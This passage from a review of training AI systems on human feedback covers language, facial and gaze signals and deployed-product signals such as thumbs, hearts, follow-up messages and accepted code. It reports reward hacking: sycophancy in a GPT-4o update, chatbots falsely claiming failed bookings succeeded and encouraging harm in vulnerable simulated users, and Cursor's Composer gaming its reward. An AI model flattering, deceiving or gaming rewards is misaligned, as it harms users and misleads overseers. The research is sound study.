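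In a simulated task with a robot arm, adding language to the push reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.10 to 0.04. A version that updated the weights from the language model's output alone did just as well, although the model still received a description of the push's effects. The push itself therefore seemed almost unnecessary when language was available, but the simulated person always used words that matched the program's features.

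Fifteen non-experts then taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and their own words. This time, the combination gave significantly more accurate weights than steering alone or language alone. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which do not correspond directly to a feature, and their steering supplied the missing detail. They ranked the combination highest but did not rate it as significantly easier to use. The researchers had shown them the driving style to teach, so the experiment measures how well people could convey a given goal, not their own preferences.

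Context also helped correct some errors. One participant's "cone" sounded like "coin", but the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a traffic cone and no coins. Another participant said "stay away" while steering towards an obstacle by mistake, and the spoken instruction reduced the effect of the steering error.

Language can also change which features the program uses. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated robot arm and corrected it in their own words. The program combined their corrections with demonstrations and had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. Other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. In a further test on a real arm, experts gave the demonstrations.

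### Adding an implicit signal to an explicit one

There is less evidence about combining explicit signals with implicit ones. In the face-reading experiments by Veeriah and by Li, button or key presses mainly taught the program what people's expressions meant. This is different from testing whether a facial expression still adds information once the person has pressed a button.

Suppose a person's press of "good" or "bad" is right 90 per cent of the time and a reading of their face is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that good and bad movements are equally common. If both signals indicate "good", the probability that the movement was good is 95 per cent. If the person presses "good" but the face indicates "bad", the probability is still 79 per cent. A single reading of the face therefore never changes the program's best guess, only how confident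 the program should be, which could help it decide when to ask again.

Even two equally accurate channels do not improve the best guess about one yes-or-no question. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 49 per cent of cases and they disagree in 42 per cent. Guessing at random when they disagree is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 49 + 21 = 70 per cent, the same as with one channel. A second channel can improve the guess if the decoders also output a confidence level, or if the person is choosing among several messages, as in the pancake task.

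An implicit signal is probably more useful when the person sends no explicit one. In Deep TAMER's bowling game, for example, trainers pressed no button at most time steps. Readings of the trainer's face could provide some information during these gaps, though readings taken a moment apart would share many of their errors. To test this, researchers could have the same people teach one agent with buttons alone and another with buttons and a camera.

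### Better decoding or extra information?

One way to test whether a second channel only repairs decoding errors is to correct the errors and see whether the channel still helps. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test in a study of commands to a virtual household robot. The robot did not learn from the commands, but like a learning agent, it had to work out what a person meant.

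Twelve people wore a headset that recorded their speech, gaze and pointing as they asked a robot to fetch or move objects. They used a complete spoken command, a complete command supported by looking or pointing, or an incomplete command such as "Bring me that" while looking or pointing. The language model GPT-4o received the words and a list of objects near the person's gaze and fingers, then suggested nine possible instructions. The researchers counted the result as correct if any of the nine was right.

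The system was 74 per cent accurate before any corrections, and speech recognition caused almost three-quarters of the errors. All the participants spoke English as a foreign language. After the researchers corrected the transcripts by hand and fixed a formatting problem, accuracy rose to 95 per cent. With the corrected transcripts, adding gaze and pointing to complete commands did not significantly improve accuracy, and the system was significantly less accurate on incomplete commands than on complete spoken ones. This suggests that gaze and pointing added little once the system had a full and accurate sentence. The researchers did not run the same statistical tests on the uncorrected transcripts, which contained more errors that gaze and pointing might have corrected.

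Gaze and pointing were also imprecise. The program counted anything within 14 degrees of the person's gaze as a possible target. At two metres, that is about half a metre in every direction, which could include both the can and the bottle on a robot arm's table.

Decoding also caused most of the mistakes in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2026), where 12 adults used speech and pointing to search for objects with a robot. The robot had learned its policy beforehand from a simulated user. It responded wrongly to 46 of 469 inputs, but the learned policy caused only about 7 of these mistakes. The robot misclassified the purpose of 15 per cent of utterances and misread 14 per cent of pointing gestures.

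An extra channel can still be worthwhile if it makes communication less tiring. In a second study by Liu and colleagues, 12 other people used their native language and could mix speech, gaze and pointing however they liked. They rated this as significantly less mentally demanding than giving complete spoken commands, and accuracy and completion time were similar. The language model took about 15 seconds to suggest instructions, which may be acceptable for fetching a drink from another room but is too slow for stopping an arm that is about to knock over a bottle.

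## Evidence from deployed products

Most people in the experiments so far gave signals because a researcher had asked them to take part. People use a chatbot or code editor to get an answer or working code, but the company behind the product can still turn their actions into training data. However, developers don't know what each user wants, so they can't check the signals against a known reward, as Cui and colleagues could in their taxi experiment.

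### From a click to a label

| What the user does | How a program can label it | Type of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad answer | Explicit |
| Adds a heart to a message | 1 with a heart, 0 without | Explicit |
| Accepts or ignores suggested code | Positive or negative reward | Implicit |
| Rephrases a question or points out a mistake | Unsatisfactory answer | Explicit in the chat, implicit as training data |
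| Stops replying | Low score for the last answer | Implicit |

Someone who writes "I said yes or no only" to a chatbot is trying to change its next answer, but probably not to train a later version. Researchers usually call such feedback implicit. Some also call hearts implicit, although people add them on purpose.

An abandoned chat is especially hard to interpret, because people leave both when an answer is useless and when it solves their problem. Pang and colleagues used the opposite signal, training a chatbot to write messages that kept people talking. Favouring messages that drew long replies gave the chatbot a 12-point lead over the baseline in annotators' judgements. But favouring messages that drew any reply at all produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people gets one more response. Favouring messages that drew joyful as well as long replies lowered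 the share of controversial messages to 8.5 per cent, half the baseline's 17 per cent.

### Who presses the button

Users rarely rate answers. In the coding assistant in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), they pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6 per cent of turns. About 83 per cent of their messages followed an answer, so a program could check those for signs of satisfaction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5 to 5 per cent in deployed products, with some groups of conversations drawing 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others.

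A low rating rate would matter little in a product with millions of users if the people who gave ratings were typical. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1 per cent of them press thumbs-up, while 4 per cent of the 200 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The company receives eight ratings of each kind and could conclude that half its users are unhappy when only a fifth are. At the same rates, a million users would produce the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

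Ratings can also skew positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the ratings in its samples from Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive in October and November 2024. Because the raters chose to respond, the paper warns against comparing its figures with those for Claude's general traffic. Converting such a figure into a satisfaction rate would require knowing how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond.

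Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may miss some serious complaints. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When an answer seemed harmful, some looked for a reporting link or wanted to tell the chatbot directly, especially if they thought the buttons only counted votes. Most alternatives to the buttons were less popular, and one participant said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

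### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, in that it tried to please users rather than give them good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

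OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If it has 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the individual scores are unchanged.

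OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so if people reward flattery, the trial and the training would both have favoured it. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

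The account does not establish how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Comparing two models that differed only in the thumbs reward would provide stronger evidence. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

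Separate experiments support the idea that people approve of answers that do not benefit them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers. The study also found that sycophantic answers could harm people's judgement, which a thumbs-up would not record.

### Training for hearts

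Meta has published a more controlled test of training on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained language models to earn more hearts from users of the Meta AI chatbot:

1. They collected a million examples of chatbot messages, a tenth of which had received a heart.
2. They trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would receive one.
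3. They trained chatbots on a combination of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.
4. They randomly assigned users to different versions and counted the hearts.

Users added hearts to about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This was a correlation, so people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

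The reward model treated every message without a heart as a 0, whether the user was annoyed, quietly satisfied or unaware of the feature. Even so, across 10 chatbot versions that had not trained on this reward, the model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version received from users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
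|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28 per cent increase was from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 0.7 to 19 per cent. The researchers calculated it as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

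The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the version with the highest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying "bye" repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often added one at the end of a pleasant chat. This looks like a credit assignment problem, in which the program credited the goodbye with a heart that the user may have meant for the whole conversation.

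Training for hearts also conflicted with safety. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly. The separate safety reward was meant to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained for hearts. The live test is good evidence that training on a reaction can produce more of that reaction, but it did not measure whether people were better off.

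### Targeting the users who can be won over

A chatbot can also adapt its behaviour to whoever is giving the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users partly because testing on real people could be unethical. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to favour highly rated answers and avoid poorly rated ones.

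In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.

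In a further test, only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the second setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give them this encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result also held without that clue.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and discouraged users from booking in subtler ways. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. A test that averages over typical users can easily miss a chatbot that misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users.

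These experiments show that ordinary training can find manipulative strategies if some users reward them, but not how many real users would. The repeated goodbyes from Meta's model are a milder example of the same problem with real feedback, though they relied on surface features of messages rather than particular people's weaknesses.

### Reading the next message

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, but not with a thumbs-down. Several recent studies use WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats.

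Studies differ on how much feedback these conversations contain. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 per cent of all user messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, while 1 per cent expressed praise. The 27 per cent rises to about 36 per cent if first messages, which have no answer to respond to, are excluded. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 17 per cent of follow-ups as negative, 1 per cent as positive and the rest as neutral. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define feedback, since a request for more detail can be a complaint about the last answer or simply the next question.

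Classification errors add to the uncertainty. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and tested whether GPT-4o mini could find the same feedback. It found only 36 per cent of the messages they had marked, and 39 per cent of those it flagged were false alarms. The language model acts as a decoder that makes errors, much like a program that classifies facial expressions.

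Even correctly classified feedback can train a model towards the wrong behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused, while Peng and colleagues found that people complained about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000 examples, or 0.3 per cent. The corrections raised the rate at which their smaller reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. For harmless questions, however, the model's accuracy in preferring helpful answers fell from 97 to 72 per cent.

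Peng and colleagues' reward model sorts reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The score for an answer is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better answer 69.7 per cent of the time on a difficult test designed to catch models that favour style over accuracy, compared with 62.8 per cent for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another widely used test, the larger version scored 86.0 per cent and the best conventional model scored 95.1 per cent. Follow-ups therefore contain useful information about quality, although some of the model's performance may come from the large language model that classified them.

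### Turning complaints into better answers

Jin and colleagues used the content of complaints as well as their tone. Their program gave a language model the original answer and the user's complaint, had it write a better answer, and trained a chatbot to prefer the new version. An AI judge compared the trained chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
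|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New answers written without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| New answers written using the complaint | 52.0% |

About 70 per cent of the improvement therefore came without the users' feedback. On AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, the two kinds of training scored almost the same, at 34.7 and 35.2 per cent. The method also depended on a conventional reward model to remove poor examples. Without this filter, the gain in comparisons like those in the table fell from 23.4 percentage points to 2.5.

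Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results from a similar approach. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained two smaller models on the new versions. For one of them, Vicuna, rewrites that used the content of WildChat complaints raised the score on short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered the score on longer, more complex questions from 28.0 to 23.4. On the complex questions, training on rewritten answers from randomly chosen conversations worked better than any method that used complaints.

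One possible reason is that complaints often contain new wishes. If someone asks for a graph and then says "label the y-axis", a program may train the chatbot to guess such wishes in advance, which could make it worse at following a detailed request exactly as written.

A newer method avoids both rewriting and a separate reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the chatbot's own model calculate how likely each word of its answer was, then repeat the calculation with the user's next message as a hint. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The learning signal for each word is

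A = ln P(word | chat and next message) − ln P(word | chat)

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05 (invented figures), then A = ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. The probability of "YES" may hardly change, in which case training has little effect on it. The method can therefore assign credit to individual words, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole answer. If the user changes the subject instead of objecting, the probabilities stay similar and the model learns little.

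The gains on general tests were mostly modest. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback raised the AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. With randomly selected conversations, the score rose only to 50.7, and the score on difficult maths and coding questions fell slightly. The method also adapted the model quickly to individual preferences, but those experiments used simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

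The WildChat studies used replayed signals from people who had talked to older ChatGPT models. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) instead describes a system that updates a personal agent during use, learning from its owner's repeated questions and corrections.

### Accepted code suggestions

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Programmers do this to save typing, so accepting a suggestion is an implicit signal that takes no extra effort.

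Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. The program receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore better than silence only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the threshold to 40 per cent by using rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

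The program also needs a rule for rejection, because people often keep typing instead of explicitly rejecting a suggestion. A similar system in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. Someone who stops to read a long suggestion could reject it by accident.

Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and begins the next update within about two hours, so the model learns from reactions to its own recent behaviour. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came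 almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

A programmer may accept code and find a mistake in it an hour later. For Composer, an agent that makes larger changes, Cursor also measures whether the code remains in the codebase. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a live comparison in which edits remained 2.28 per cent more often after training and dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13 per cent. These changes are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

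Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward.

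Jackson and his co-authors argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done reject results that an automated test would accept. That is plausible when an agent fails to produce code, but less so when it flatters the user, since early users seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Consent and the law

Rephrasing a question is less obviously feedback than pressing thumbs-down, so users may not realise that a company could train on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent when developers use such data. Jin and colleagues expect users to write more feedback if they know that models learn from it, which would make some implicit signals explicit.

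The European Union has stricter rules for signals from the face and voice. Its AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover every use of emotion recognition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, so a company could still sell a home robot that reads emotions from its owner's face if it met the other legal requirements.

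According to the law firm CMS, the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, as when a call centre tracks its employees' emotions through webcams and voice recognition. The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover a program that looks for frustration in the words a programmer types. The news site Biometric Update reports that the guidelines also count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not merely detecting a smile.

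That distinction affects robots that learn from faces. Arakawa's program sorted expressions into categories such as happiness and anger, so using it to train a factory robot from its operators' reactions would probably break the ban. Cui's decoder predicted a reward from facial movements without naming an emotion. A company might argue that using the decoder is allowed, but a regulator could reply that it still infers whether the worker is pleased.

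In the United States, Colorado and California added brain data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, though Connecticut's change is due to take effect in July 2026. These laws regulate how companies handle the data but do not ban learning from it. California lets people limit how companies use their neural data, but its definition excludes information inferred from other sources, such as a video of someone's face. Colorado generally requires consent for sensitive data, but its definition covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. An EEG headset that records its owner's brain activity all day, but uses it only to signal a robot arm's mistakes, might therefore fall outside Colorado's rule.
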